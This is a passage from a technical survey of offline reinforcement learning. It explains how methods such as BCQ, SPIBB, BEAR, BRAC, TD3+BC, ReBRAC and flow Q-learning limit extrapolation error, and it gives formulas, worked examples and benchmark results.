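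This training gives the critic no information about the true values of unseen actions. In the regression problem, the true function keeps rising outside the data, so an estimate that falls there is wrong. The paper argues that a network cannot learn the trend beyond its data, and that an offline policy is safer if the critic's highest estimate lies within the data.

PARS builds on TD3+BC, an actor-critic method that also pulls the actor towards logged actions. These are average normalised scores on D4RL:

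| Tasks | TD3+BC | Best earlier method | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (8 datasets) | 20.5 | 60.6 | 81.6 |
| Adroit (8 datasets) | 64.7 | 75.0 | 79.9 |
| Locomotion (12 datasets) | 58.2 | 76.3 | 77.3 |

PARS improves on the best earlier method mostly in AntMaze. On the two largest mazes it scored 66.4 and 51.4, against earlier bests of 22.4 and 14.2. On locomotion it leads by one point, which is weak evidence of an improvement because PARS was tuned over about ten settings, though earlier methods were tuned too. PARS also used ensembles of 4 or 10 critics, so its gain over TD3+BC does not come only from the two additions.

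Better control of unseen actions may not fully explain the gains. Reward scaling with layer normalisation also helped implicit Q-learning, which avoids evaluating unseen actions, raising its score on a large maze from 45.4 to 60.4. The penalty on impossible actions added almost nothing there.

### The dispute over Atari logs

In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) got good results from standard methods with no protection against extrapolation error. They recorded everything deep Q-network (DQN) agents experienced while learning 60 Atari games, about 50 million transitions per agent, and trained new networks on these logs. A score of 100% matches the fully trained online DQN.

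| Offline method | Median score | Games won against online DQN |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, original optimiser | 83.4% | 17 |
| DQN, Adam optimiser | 111.9% | 41 |
| QR-DQN, which estimates the distribution of returns | 118.9% | 45 |
| REM, which trains random mixtures of many Q-estimates | 123.8% | 49 |

Switching to Adam, a different rule for adjusting the parameters, was enough to take plain DQN from losing most games to winning most of them. The scores are somewhat inflated because Agarwal and colleagues reported the best result during training, which they found by playing the games. Performance declined when training went on too long, and someone with only a log would not know when to stop.

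Agarwal and colleagues also repeated the first Hopper-style test on three simulated bodies, using the full million-step record from a noisy DDPG agent. Offline DDPG again did badly, but TD3, a newer actor-critic method, clearly beat the agent that had collected the data. They concluded that extrapolation error may explain failure on diverse data only for weak algorithms like DDPG. But TD3 computes its targets from the lower of two critics' estimates, so it already has some protection against overestimation.

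Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, then tested DQN, QR-DQN and REM on nine Atari games with 10 million transitions from a single, partly trained DQN. Even QR-DQN, the best of the three, generally did worse than the noisy policy that had produced the data. A version of batch-constrained Q-learning, which considers only actions that the behaviour policy was reasonably likely to take, beat every other method. On most games, though, it only matched the data-collecting agent with its noise removed, which Fujimoto and colleagues describe as closer to robust imitation.

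The smaller dataset doesn't explain the difference. When Agarwal and colleagues kept a random 10% of their logs, or about 5 million transitions, QR-DQN and REM still roughly matched online DQN on most of the five games they tested. Performance collapsed at 1%, so a small enough dataset does hurt. But 5 million varied transitions worked better than 10 million from one policy, even allowing for differences in games and training time.

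The log is varied because a DQN passes through many policies over 50 million steps of training. Along the way it tries many of the actions it wrongly rates highly, so the log contains their results. The single policy in the later benchmark acted randomly 20% of the time in most episodes, so probably no action was completely missing near its usual path. But in a game with 18 actions, each would come up at random less than 1% of the time, and long runs of unusual actions would be rarer still.

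*A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) varied the data while keeping the game and the algorithms fixed. On a simplified version of Breakout, offline DQN scored 0.01 when trained on expert data and 0.39 when trained on the full log of an agent's training, which is more varied. Behavior cloning did better on both datasets, scoring 0.82 and 0.67. On Space Invaders, DQN did better than cloning on the full log, scoring 1.29 to cloning's 0.62.

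## Batch-constrained Q-learning, which chooses only actions like those in the data

An overrated unseen action can only distort other values if a Bellman backup uses its value. Fujimoto and colleagues, who had shown the problem on Hopper, proposed leaving such actions out of the backup. In a problem small enough for a table, this takes one extra condition under the maximum. If $\mathcal{B}$ is the dataset, or "batch", the target becomes

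$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'\,:\,(s',a')\in\mathcal{B}} Q(s',a').$$

Batch-constrained Q-learning takes the maximum only over actions that the dataset records for the next state. The learned policy also chooses only among actions recorded for the current state.

### What the tabular rule guarantees

A policy is *batch-constrained* if the dataset includes every action it takes in every state it reaches. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that in a deterministic environment, where each action in a given state has only one possible outcome, the values computed from the data are exactly right under every reward function if and only if the policy is batch-constrained. For any other policy, the values may be right under a particular reward function, but only by chance.

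A second condition is that the batch is *coherent*, meaning that every next state in it is also the starting state of some record, unless the episode ends there. Complete episodes always satisfy this, but episodes cut off early may not. With a coherent batch, the policy always has a recorded action to take next. In a deterministic environment, the method then converges to the best batch-constrained policy, given the usual conditions on learning rates and repeated sampling of every record. If the data include every state-action pair infinitely often, the constraint excludes no actions, and the method converges to the true optimum, as Q-learning does.

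In the small example below, two poor episodes start in state S, and γ is 0.9.

| Episode | State | Action | Reward | Next state | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | left | 0 | M | 9 |
| 1 | M | down | 1 | end | 1 |
| 2 | S | right | −6 | T | 2.1 |
| 2 | T | up | 0 | M | 9 |
| 2 | M | up | 10 | end | 10 |

The first episode has a discounted return of 0.9 and the second a return of 2.1. The learned policy goes left from S, as in the first episode, and then up from M, as in the second, for a return of 9. Copying the recorded actions in proportion to their frequency would give an average return of about 1.7. If M had another action that nobody tried, with a true value of 0 and an initial table value of 20, ordinary Q-learning would choose it and raise the value of going left from S to 18. The batch-constrained rule considers only the actions recorded at M, so it would never use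 the 20.

Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that the method matches or beats any behaviour policy from any state in the batch. Strictly, this holds only for behaviour that appears in the batch. If clinicians occasionally used an excellent treatment but no record included it, their true average return could still be higher than the method's.

### The deep algorithm

With continuous actions, the same state and action almost never occur twice, so a literal version of the rule would leave one choice per state. Batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) instead restricts the policy to actions that are likely given the data. Each training step goes as follows:

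1. The algorithm draws 100 transitions and trains a generative model to reproduce their actions. The model is a *variational autoencoder*. One network compresses a state and action into a short random code, and another rebuilds the action from the state and the code. Random codes fed into the second network then produce new actions resembling those recorded in similar states.
2. For each next state, the model proposes $n$ = 10 actions.
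3. A small *perturbation network* adjusts each proposal by at most Φ in any dimension.
4. Two Q-networks score the adjusted actions. For each action, the algorithm adds 75% of the lower score to 25% of the higher one, and it puts the best of the ten results into the target.
5. Both Q-networks move towards this target, and the perturbation network moves in the direction that raises the first Q-network's score.

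Written out, the target is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{i}\Big[\lambda \min_{j=1,2} Q_j(s',a_i) + (1-\lambda)\max_{j=1,2} Q_j(s',a_i)\Big], \qquad \lambda = 0.75.$$

In use, the policy generates and adjusts ten actions for the current state and takes the one that the first Q-network scores highest.

Setting λ to 1 gives *clipped double Q-learning*, which uses only the lower score. TD3 uses the same rule, which gave it some protection in the earlier tests. If both scores have independent standard normal errors, the lower one is on average 0.56 too low, which counteracts the upward bias from taking the maximum.

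The weighted score equals the average of the two estimates minus (λ − ½) times the gap between them. With estimates of 6 and 10 and λ = 0.75, BCQ uses 7, while clipped double Q-learning would use 6. Fujimoto and colleagues expect the gap to be wider in states with little data, so the penalty should steer the policy towards familiar states. Larger ensembles measure uncertainty better than two networks do.

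The settings $n$ and Φ determine how far the method departs from imitation. With $n$ = 1 and Φ = 0, the policy takes whatever action the generative model proposes, which is close to behavioural cloning. A larger $n$ gives the policy more proposed actions to choose from, and a larger Φ lets those actions move further from the data. If Φ spans the whole action range and $n$ grows without limit, BCQ approaches ordinary Q-learning, and extrapolation error returns. On expert data, raising Φ lowered performance and made the value estimates less stable.

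### Results on four tasks

Fujimoto and colleagues ran BCQ on the three earlier tests and a fourth with noisy demonstrations, using simulated bodies such as Hopper and HalfCheetah. They compared it with DDPG, a version of DQN that splits each action dimension into ten values, and two forms of cloning, one of which was BCQ's generative model acting without Q-networks. BCQ used the same settings throughout.

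| Task | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | 1 million steps from a DDPG agent in training, with strong noise | BCQ did best |
| Concurrent | the growing buffer of a DDPG agent training at the same time | BCQ did best |
| Imitation | 1 million steps from an expert | plain cloning did best |
| Imperfect demonstrations | 100,000 steps from an expert with added noise | BCQ did best, far above the demonstrator |

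BCQ was the only method to match or beat the behaviour policy on all four tasks, and its value estimates stayed stable on Hopper, unlike those of DDPG and DQN. Cloning won on expert data, as expected, because the recorded actions leave little to improve.

The noisy demonstrations better test whether BCQ does more than imitate. The demonstrator acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. A clone trained on squared error learns the average action in each state. If the expert would apply a force of 0.8 and the random forces average zero, the clone learns about 0.56, which may be a bad action even though most of the data are good. BCQ can sample the expert's action and the random ones separately from its generative model, then use its Q-networks to choose between them.

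BCQ can also learn from data with no good behaviour to copy. It learned two simple tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, from 5,000 random steps. DDPG did too, because random actions cover such small problems well. These results show that BCQ does more than imitate, but not that these tasks require its constraint.

### A probability threshold for discrete actions

When there are only a few actions, a cloned network can give each one a probability, so the algorithm does not need to sample or perturb actions. For their Atari benchmark, Fujimoto and colleagues allowed an action only if its probability, divided by that of the most likely action, exceeded a threshold τ of 0.3. The Q-network then chose among the allowed actions, both when computing the backup and when playing the game.

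Suppose the network gives 2 units of insulin a probability of 0.50 in some state, 3 units 0.30, 1 unit 0.14 and 9 units 0.001. Dividing each by the largest probability gives ratios of 1, 0.6, 0.28 and 0.002, so a τ of 0.3 leaves only 2 and 3 units. The threshold is relative so that it adapts to the state. If clinicians spread their choices evenly over ten doses, all ten pass. The method reduces to Q-learning when τ is 0 and to imitating the most common action when τ is near 1.

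This rule helps explain why BCQ mostly just matched the data-collecting agent on Atari. Given how rarely that agent acted at random, its preferred action in a game with 18 actions had a probability of about 0.85 and each of the others about 0.009, a ratio of about 0.01. With an accurate model of the data, the rule would exclude every action except the preferred one. BCQ could choose between actions only where the model failed to distinguish states in which the agent preferred different actions. A lower threshold would have allowed more improvement, but BCQ would have had to rely on actions with few records.

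BCQ often needs another change for medical data, because decisions come at irregular intervals. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, adapted it to warfarin, an anti-clotting drug whose dose doctors adjust at clinic visits. If the next visit comes $k$ time steps later, the target adds up the discounted rewards in between and multiplies the next state's value by $\gamma^k$ instead of $\gamma$. With a daily $\gamma$ of 0.99, that factor is 0.93 after a week and 0.55 after 60 days. In test environments with variable timing, only methods with this correction learned the best policy.

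### Random outcomes and rarely seen pairs

The guarantee of exact values does not hold when outcomes are partly random. A single record makes an action available, but it is too little data to estimate the action's value reliably. A dose that sometimes causes dangerously low glucose can therefore be treated as safe in the backup if its only record shows no harm. Values are exact under any reward only if the outcome frequencies in the data equal the true probabilities for every state and action the policy reaches, which may take unlimited data.

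Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, dealt with this by counting records. Their method, SPIBB, requires a known behaviour policy, which they call the baseline. ("Bootstrapping" here means falling back on that baseline.) If a state-action pair has fewer than $N$ records, the new policy takes the action exactly as often as the baseline does. All the remaining probability goes to the best of the well-recorded actions. A looser variant may also reduce the probability of rarely seen actions, but never raise it. Laroche and colleagues illustrate both with four actions:

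| Action | Estimated value | Records | Baseline | SPIBB | Looser variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | few | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | enough | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | enough | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | few | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Tabular batch-constrained Q-learning would always take action 4 if it appeared in the data even once. Both forms of SPIBB leave its probability at 0.2, so an overestimate of 10 in its value adds 2γ to the backup target instead of 10γ.

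Laroche and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SPIBB's policy is no worse than the baseline by more than

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{X}||\mathcal{A}|2^{|\mathcal{X}|}}{\delta}} - \text{(estimated improvement)}.$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, and $|\mathcal{X}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The theorem applies to finite problems whose data come from the baseline. The looser variant has no such guarantee.

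The bound is far too loose to choose $N$ in practice. The main test uses a grid of 25 states with four actions and γ = 0.95, and no return can exceed 1. With $N$ = 20 and δ = 0.05, the bound's first term is about 128. Reducing it to 0.1 would require about 33 million records per state-action pair. The support for thresholds like 10 or 20 therefore comes from experiments.

In that grid, a move goes in the requested direction only 75% of the time. Laroche and colleagues generated random datasets and trained policies on them 100,000 times, then examined both the average and the worst 1% of runs. Plain learning beat the baseline on average but sometimes produced disastrous policies, even with large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that these datasets might hold only one or two records of them, and a lucky outcome made such actions look good. In the worst 1% of runs, the looser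 form of SPIBB stayed above the baseline, and SPIBB itself fell slightly below it only with low thresholds and the smallest datasets.

On randomly generated problems with a poor baseline, SPIBB's caution made it do worse than plain learning on small datasets. With a very good baseline, only the SPIBB methods remained safe in the worst runs. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) softens the cut-off by allowing small changes on uncertain state-action pairs, and reports better safety and average performance than SPIBB at $N$ = 10.

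Counting records is harder when states are continuous. For a simulated helicopter, Laroche and colleagues counted nearby states as partial matches, and SPIBB with a neural network improved on the baseline, while plain DQN did much worse than the baseline. Partial matching worked because the distance between helicopter states reflects how similar they are. Distance between Atari screens is a poor guide to similarity, and Fujimoto and colleagues left SPIBB out of their benchmark partly because it had no ready way to count records for Atari games.

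### Rare good actions and poor proposals

BCQ can only choose among actions close to what its generative model proposes. If the best action makes up 1% of the behaviour policy's choices in a state, ten proposals include it about 10% of the time, and 100 proposals about 63%. Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020), in *EMaQ*, studied this dependence by removing the perturbation network and keeping only the choice among $N$ samples. With $N$ = 1, the backup computes the value of the behaviour policy itself. As $N$ grows, it approaches the value of the best policy within the behaviour policy's *support*, the set of actions to which it gives non-negligible probability. The remaining shortfall is at most

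$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s \Delta(s,N),$$

where $\Delta(s,N)$ is the gap in state $s$ between the best supported action and the average best of $N$ samples. If the 1% action is worth 1 and all others 0, Δ is 0.90 for ten samples and 0.37 for 100.

Taking more samples also includes more of the model's mistakes. If 1% of its proposals resemble nothing in the data, 100 samples will include at least one of them 63% of the time, and BCQ will choose it if the Q-network overestimates its value enough to rank it highest. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore treat a small $N$ as a safeguard, and found that surprisingly small values were enough on their benchmarks. In their 2019 paper on bootstrapping error, Kumar and colleagues instead criticised BCQ's constraint as too restrictive.

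A better generative model eases this trade-off. Ghasemipour and colleagues argue that variational autoencoders are a weak choice because the codes they assign to real actions often do not match the distribution from which codes are later sampled. They instead used a model that generates an action one dimension at a time. Fujimoto and colleagues had found that with slightly different settings, BCQ's value estimates on HalfCheetah sometimes became unstable after 750,000 or more training steps. The policy still performed well, but they suspected that the generative model was proposing actions unlike those in the data.

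BCQ has done much worse with human demonstrations. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, compared it with plain cloning on simulated robot arms. These are success rates in percent, each from the best point in training:

| Task and data | Cloning | BCQ |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, data from partly trained programs | 65.3 | 91.3 |
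| Move a can, data from partly trained programs | 64.7 | 75.3 |
| Move a can, one skilled person | 95.3 | 88.7 |
| Move a can, six people of mixed skill | 86.0 | 62.7 |
| Fit a nut on a rod, one skilled person | 78.7 | 50.0 |
| Fit a nut on a rod, six people of mixed skill | 52.7 | 14.0 |

In another dataset, one person made two attempts from each of 100 starting positions, first moving the can correctly and then throwing it away. The rewards marked which attempts had succeeded, which should have given BCQ an advantage over cloning, but BCQ succeeded 44.7% of the time and cloning succeeded 64.0% of the time.

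The human results come from BCQ without its perturbation network. With the network, BCQ did much worse on those data, even at the original bound of 0.05. People may also act on earlier events that the current state does not show, but plain cloning has the same handicap. The autoencoder does not seem to be the main problem either. When Mandlekar and colleagues replaced it with the type of action model that their cloning method used, BCQ generally did worse. Sampling actions directly from such a model thus tended to work better than using Q-networks to choose among its samples, which suggests that the value estimates were misleading even for actions close to the data.

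## Support constraints and penalties for departing from past behaviour

BCQ keeps a policy near the data by drawing its actions from a model of past behaviour. In their 2019 paper on bootstrapping error, Kumar and colleagues objected that this ties the policy to how often each action appears in the data, when it only needs to avoid actions that hardly appear. A *distribution constraint* keeps the new policy's action probabilities close to the behaviour policy's. A *support constraint* allows any probabilities, provided the new policy never takes an action that the behaviour policy takes with probability below a threshold ε.

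Suppose that, for patients in some state, clinicians chose among ten doses almost uniformly at random. Every dose has plenty of records, so the Q-function should be able to rank them. A policy that matched the clinicians' probabilities would still give the best dose only about 10% of the time. Under a support constraint with a threshold of 5%, a policy could give the best dose every time. BCQ is less strict than exact matching, since ten samples from the clinicians' policy would include the best dose about 65% of the time. If the clinicians gave 2 units in 99% of cases, exact matching and the support constraint would both leave the policy almost no choice.

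The argument for a support constraint depends on a flexible network estimating the value of every action within the support about equally well, whether common or fairly rare. That is optimistic, because common actions dominate the training loss. Kumar and colleagues tried weighting each record by the inverse of its action's probability under the behaviour policy, as their theory recommends, but it helped little.

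### The bound behind BEAR

Kumar and colleagues called their method bootstrapping error accumulation reduction (BEAR), and derived it from a bound on how far a constrained policy falls short of the best one. Let Π be the set of policies that the backup may choose from. After many backups, the average shortfall in value is at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,C(\Pi)\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\delta(s,a)]\Big]+\frac{\alpha(\Pi)}{1-\gamma}.$$

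Here $\delta(s,a)$ bounds the Bellman error at a state-action pair. The *concentrability coefficient* $C(\Pi)$ measures how much more often a state can occur under the permitted policies than in the data. It equals 1 if Π contains only the behaviour policy, and it can be infinite if a permitted policy reaches states absent from the data. The *suboptimality constant* $\alpha(\Pi)$ is the most value a single backup can lose because Π excludes the best policy.

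A larger Π lowers the second term because it excludes fewer good policies, but it raises the first because it includes policies that visit poorly covered states and take poorly estimated actions. At γ = 0.99, the first term is multiplied by 9,900 and the second by 100, so with $C(\Pi)$ = 1, an average Bellman error of 0.01 contributes as much as losing 0.99 of value in a backup.

For a support constraint, one threshold controls both terms. Kumar and colleagues proved that $C(\Pi)$ is then at most the behaviour policy's own coefficient multiplied by

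$$1+\frac{\gamma(1-\epsilon)}{(1-\gamma)f(\epsilon)},$$

where $f(\epsilon)$ is the data frequency of the rarest state that permitted policies can reach. If that state makes up 0.1% of the data, the multiplier at ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99 is about 94,000. The theorem therefore guarantees a finite error but gives no practical way to choose ε.

In a small grid world that illustrates the trade-off, the goal is in the bottom-left corner, but the behaviour policy heads for the bottom-right corner with a little random exploration. Unrestricted backups carried large errors from the barely explored region into the well-covered one. Backups that used the behaviour policy's own actions had smaller errors, but they estimated the value of a policy that goes to the wrong corner. A support constraint kept most of the error in the barely explored region while still allowing a good route to the goal.

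### Comparing small samples of actions

BEAR needs a constraint that it can enforce by gradient descent without knowing the behaviour policy's probabilities. It uses *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which compares two sets of sampled actions. Let $x$ and $x'$ stand for actions sampled from the new policy, and $y$ and $y'$ for actions sampled from a cloned behaviour policy. With a bar for the average over all pairs of samples,

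$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\overline{k(x,x')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)}+\overline{k(y,y')}.$$

The *kernel* $k$ measures similarity, for example $k(x,y)=\exp(-|x-y|/10)$. The first and last terms are average similarities within each set, and the middle term subtracts the similarity between the sets.

Suppose the behaviour samples are 1, 2 and 3 units of insulin. A policy that always gives 2 units has a squared discrepancy of 0.04, one that always gives 3 units has 0.10, and one that always gives 5 units has 0.43. The measure penalises the dose outside the recorded range most, but it also penalises always giving a single dose inside that range, so it is only an approximate support constraint. Kumar and colleagues argue that small samples improve the approximation, because a distribution's range can be estimated more reliably than its shape from a handful of actions. In their simulations, a uniform distribution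 over the same range sometimes had a slightly lower discrepancy than a second sample from the original distribution.

BEAR trains the actor to favour actions with high Q-values, subject to a limit of 0.05 on the average MMD. It raises the weight on this constraint when the MMD exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. Estimating the MMD from four or five samples worked slightly better than using ten. For the backup, BEAR samples several actions from the actor, scores them with BCQ's mixture of the lowest and highest Q-estimates, and uses the highest-scoring one.

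Kumar and colleagues tested BEAR on simulated locomotion tasks, using datasets of a million transitions collected by a random, partly trained or near-optimal policy. On the partly trained policy's data, BEAR clearly beat both BCQ and unconstrained TD3. BCQ often did little better than behaviour cloning there. On the random policy's data, BEAR exceeded the average return in the dataset and unconstrained learning also often did well, but BCQ did poorly. On the near-optimal policy's data, BEAR matched that policy's performance. However, BEAR's performance sometimes declined during long training runs.

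### What a Kullback–Leibler penalty does

A softer alternative subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy departs from past behaviour. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average log-ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the behaviour policy's, taken under the new policy. In a single state, with behaviour policy $\pi_b$ and penalty strength β, the objective is

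$$J(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)Q(a)-\beta\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_b(a)}.$$

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_b(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_a \pi_b(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $Q(a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_b(a)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ gives each action a probability proportional to its old probability times $e^{Q/\beta}$. This optimum is unique because a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

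The table shows three actions, the rarest of which has a badly mistaken estimate. The last three columns give the new policy's probabilities under two penalties and under a support constraint.

| Behaviour probability | Estimated value | KL, β = 1 | KL, β = 2 | Support, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 6% | 45% | 0% |
| 0.399 | 2 | 11% | 49% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 10 (mistaken) | 83% | 7% | 0% |

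At β = 1, the multiplier $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, outweighs a behaviour probability of one in a thousand. If the third action's true value is 0 and the other estimates are right, the policy earns 0.28 on average, far less than the behaviour policy's 1.40. Doubling β nearly removes the mistake but also keeps the policy close to the behaviour policy, and it earns 1.42. The policy earns at most about 1.46 at any value of β, but 2 under the support constraint. However, if the estimate of 10 were correct, the support constraint would exclude the best action.

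A KL penalty discourages rare actions without forbidding them. Always choosing an action with behaviour probability $p$ incurs a penalty of β ln(1/$p$), which is 6.9β for a probability of one in a thousand and only twice that for one in a million. The penalty is infinite only at a probability of exactly zero, which a Gaussian model of past behaviour never assigns. A large enough overestimate of an action's value can therefore outweigh the penalty for any fixed β, and bootstrapped values can grow without limit. Fine-tuning of language models uses the same penalty, with the original model in place of the behaviour policy.

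*Value Flows* (2025) instead chooses the best of $N$ actions sampled from a cloned policy, and notes that this implicitly imposes a KL constraint. However large the value estimates become, no action can be more than $N$ times as likely as under the cloned policy, so the KL divergence is at most $\ln N$. With ten samples, the mistaken action in the example would have a probability of about 1%.

### BRAC and the case against support matching

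Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared these penalties within a common framework, behaviour-regularised actor-critic (BRAC). A penalty can apply only when the actor is updated, or it can also enter the backup:

$$y=r+\gamma\Big[Q(s',a')-\beta\,D\big(\pi(\cdot|s'),\pi_b(\cdot|s')\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ is the chosen measure of divergence. With the penalty in the backup, an action loses value if it leads to states where the policy will depart from past behaviour later. Wu and colleagues found this version slightly better in most cases, but also slightly more sensitive to its settings.

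They collected five datasets for each of four simulated bodies, using partly trained policies with various amounts of noise. These are average returns over the five datasets:

| Task | Data policy without noise | Cloning | BCQ | BEAR | MMD in the backup | KL in the backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,241 | 1,251 | 1,781 | 2,015 | 2,684 | 2,561 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,206 | 3,908 | 5,559 | 5,326 | 6,300 | 6,169 |
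| Hopper | 1,202 | 559 | 1,603 | 1,476 | 2,036 | 2,389 |
| Walker2d | 1,439 | 1,205 | 1,959 | 2,536 | 3,090 | 3,096 |

Both simple penalties beat BEAR and BCQ on every task, though BEAR's Hopper average includes a zero from one dataset on which its Q-values diverged. KL did about as well as MMD. Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move between actions, gave similar results, as did a form of KL that needs no model of the behaviour policy. Wu and colleagues also briefly tried divergences designed for support matching and saw no clear benefit.

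This contradicts Kumar and colleagues, who found that a KL constraint did worse than MMD on medium-quality Hopper and Walker2d data even after careful tuning. Wu and colleagues partly explain the difference by reporting that KL also looked worse in their tests when they reused settings tuned for MMD. They also found that BEAR's policy almost never stayed within its MMD limit at the recommended setting. The weight on the constraint kept rising, so in practice BEAR applied a large penalty.

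The experiments are weaker evidence against support constraints in general. Wu and colleagues suspect that the noise in their data produced more varied states rather than more varied actions in each state. If so, matching the action probabilities of past behaviour would have had a similar effect to staying within its support. They expect the difference to matter more in small state spaces, where the data can contain many actions for the same state.

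Tuning also mattered a great deal. Wu and colleagues searched 30 combinations of learning rate and penalty strength for each method and task, and chose the best by running the policies in the simulator. The average learned Q-value predicted poorly which settings worked, even when training had not diverged. BRAC did much worse in later tests on D4RL. Over 15 locomotion datasets, the version that penalises only the actor had a total normalised score of 284, compared with 595 for behaviour cloning.

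### TD3+BC and ReBRAC

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reported those totals and showed that a much simpler penalty could reach 979. Their method, TD3+BC, leaves TD3's critic unchanged and trains the actor to maximise

$$\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-(\pi(s)-a)^2,\qquad \lambda=\frac{2.5}{\text{average }|Q|},$$

where $a$ is the logged action. The squared term is behavioural cloning. Dividing by the average size of the Q-values keeps the balance between the two terms similar across tasks. Without this step, multiplying every reward by 100 would make the cloning term almost irrelevant. The only other change is to rescale each feature of the state to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

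TD3+BC performed about as well as Fisher-BRC, the best of the compared methods, which scored 975 and also trains a generative model. Conservative Q-learning scored 764. TD3+BC took 39 minutes to train, while conservative Q-learning took over four hours. Changing the constant from 2.5 to 2 or 3 made little difference, but changing it to 1 or 4 reduced performance on some tasks.

The penalty pulls the actor towards recorded actions whether or not they were good. On HalfCheetah data from a random policy, where the behaviour is nearly uniform, TD3+BC scored 10.2, compared with 32.2 for Fisher-BRC. Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) tuned TD3+BC extensively in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* and got 30.9 on this task. That suggests the default penalty was too strong for random data.

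Fujimoto and Gu also found that policies trained offline were unreliable from one episode to the next, even when their average return was good. Policies trained online with TD3 were much steadier. TD3+BC's policy is deterministic, so random action choices cannot explain the variation. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that the policies generalise poorly to states they did not see in training.

Tarasov and colleagues built ReBRAC by adding a second, separately weighted penalty to the backup. They also added layer normalisation, an extra hidden layer, larger training batches for locomotion and a discount factor of 0.999 for AntMaze. ReBRAC's average normalised score on 18 locomotion datasets was 81.2, compared with 70.3 for tuned TD3+BC. Its average was 76.8 on AntMaze and 58.6 on Adroit, compared with 28.7 and 49.9 for TD3+BC.

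To find out what was responsible, they removed one component at a time:

| Version | Average over all tasks |
|---|---|
| Full ReBRAC | 72.2 |
| without the penalty in the backup | 71.5 |
| with one shared strength for both penalties | 71.6 |
| without the extra layer | 61.9 |
| without layer normalisation | 38.0 |
| without the actor penalty | 11.4 |

The actor penalty is essential, while the penalty in the backup adds almost nothing, which fits the small advantage Wu and colleagues found for it. Even with the actor penalty, the AntMaze score fell to zero without layer normalisation, probably because the critic's values can still diverge when the policy departs only slightly from the data.

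The right penalty strength still varies between datasets. ReBRAC averaged 44.1 on Adroit with a randomly chosen setting and 58.6 with the best of ten, which Tarasov and colleagues identified by running the policies in the simulator.

### Flow Q-learning and behaviour with several peaks

TD3+BC's penalty is lowest at the average logged action, as is the loss in behaviour cloning with squared error. If half the clinicians give 2 units in some state and half give 8, the penalty pulls the policy towards 5. A support constraint would exclude that dose because no clinician gave it.

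Park, Li and Levine (2025), in *Flow Q-Learning*, avoid the averaging by using a more flexible model of past behaviour. They train a *flow-matching* model, which starts from random noise $z$ and turns it into an action through a series of small steps, ten by default. To train it, they mix a logged action with noise and teach the network the direction from the noise to the action. This model learns only to imitate. A separate policy, $\mu_\omega$, turns the same noise into an action in one step and minimises

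$$-Q(s,\mu_\omega(s,z))+\alpha\,\lVert\mu_\omega(s,z)-\mu_\theta(s,z)\rVert^2,$$

where $\mu_\theta$ is the imitation model and α the penalty strength. If one noise value produces 2 units in the imitation model and another produces 8, the penalty pulls the policy towards 2 in the first case and 8 in the second. The Q-function can then shift probability towards the better dose.

Averaged over the noise, this penalty is at least as large as the squared Wasserstein distance between the two policies. Unlike KL, it therefore depends on the distance between actions. The penalty is small for moving from 2 units to 2.1, even if nobody ever gave 2.1, and large for moving to 9. This makes sense if nearby doses have similar effects, but a steep enough error in the Q-function can still outweigh the penalty.

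On 50 tasks from OGBench, a newer and harder benchmark than D4RL, flow Q-learning averaged 43.8 and ReBRAC 31.0. The gains were largest where the data contain several distinct ways of acting. ReBRAC scored higher on the giant ant maze, 26 to 9, and on D4RL's Adroit tasks, 59 to 52. The penalty strength again needed tuning for each environment.

Park and colleagues also tested other ways of using the Q-function with the same networks. Training the flow model itself to raise the Q-value, which requires sending gradients back through all its steps, scored 28.6 on average. Cloning the logged actions with weights proportional to $e^{Q/\beta}$ averaged 16.0, although in theory it leads to exactly the KL-regularised optimum. With such weights, a few records can dominate. In the three-action example at β = 1, one record of the mistaken action would count as much as about 8,100 records of the first.

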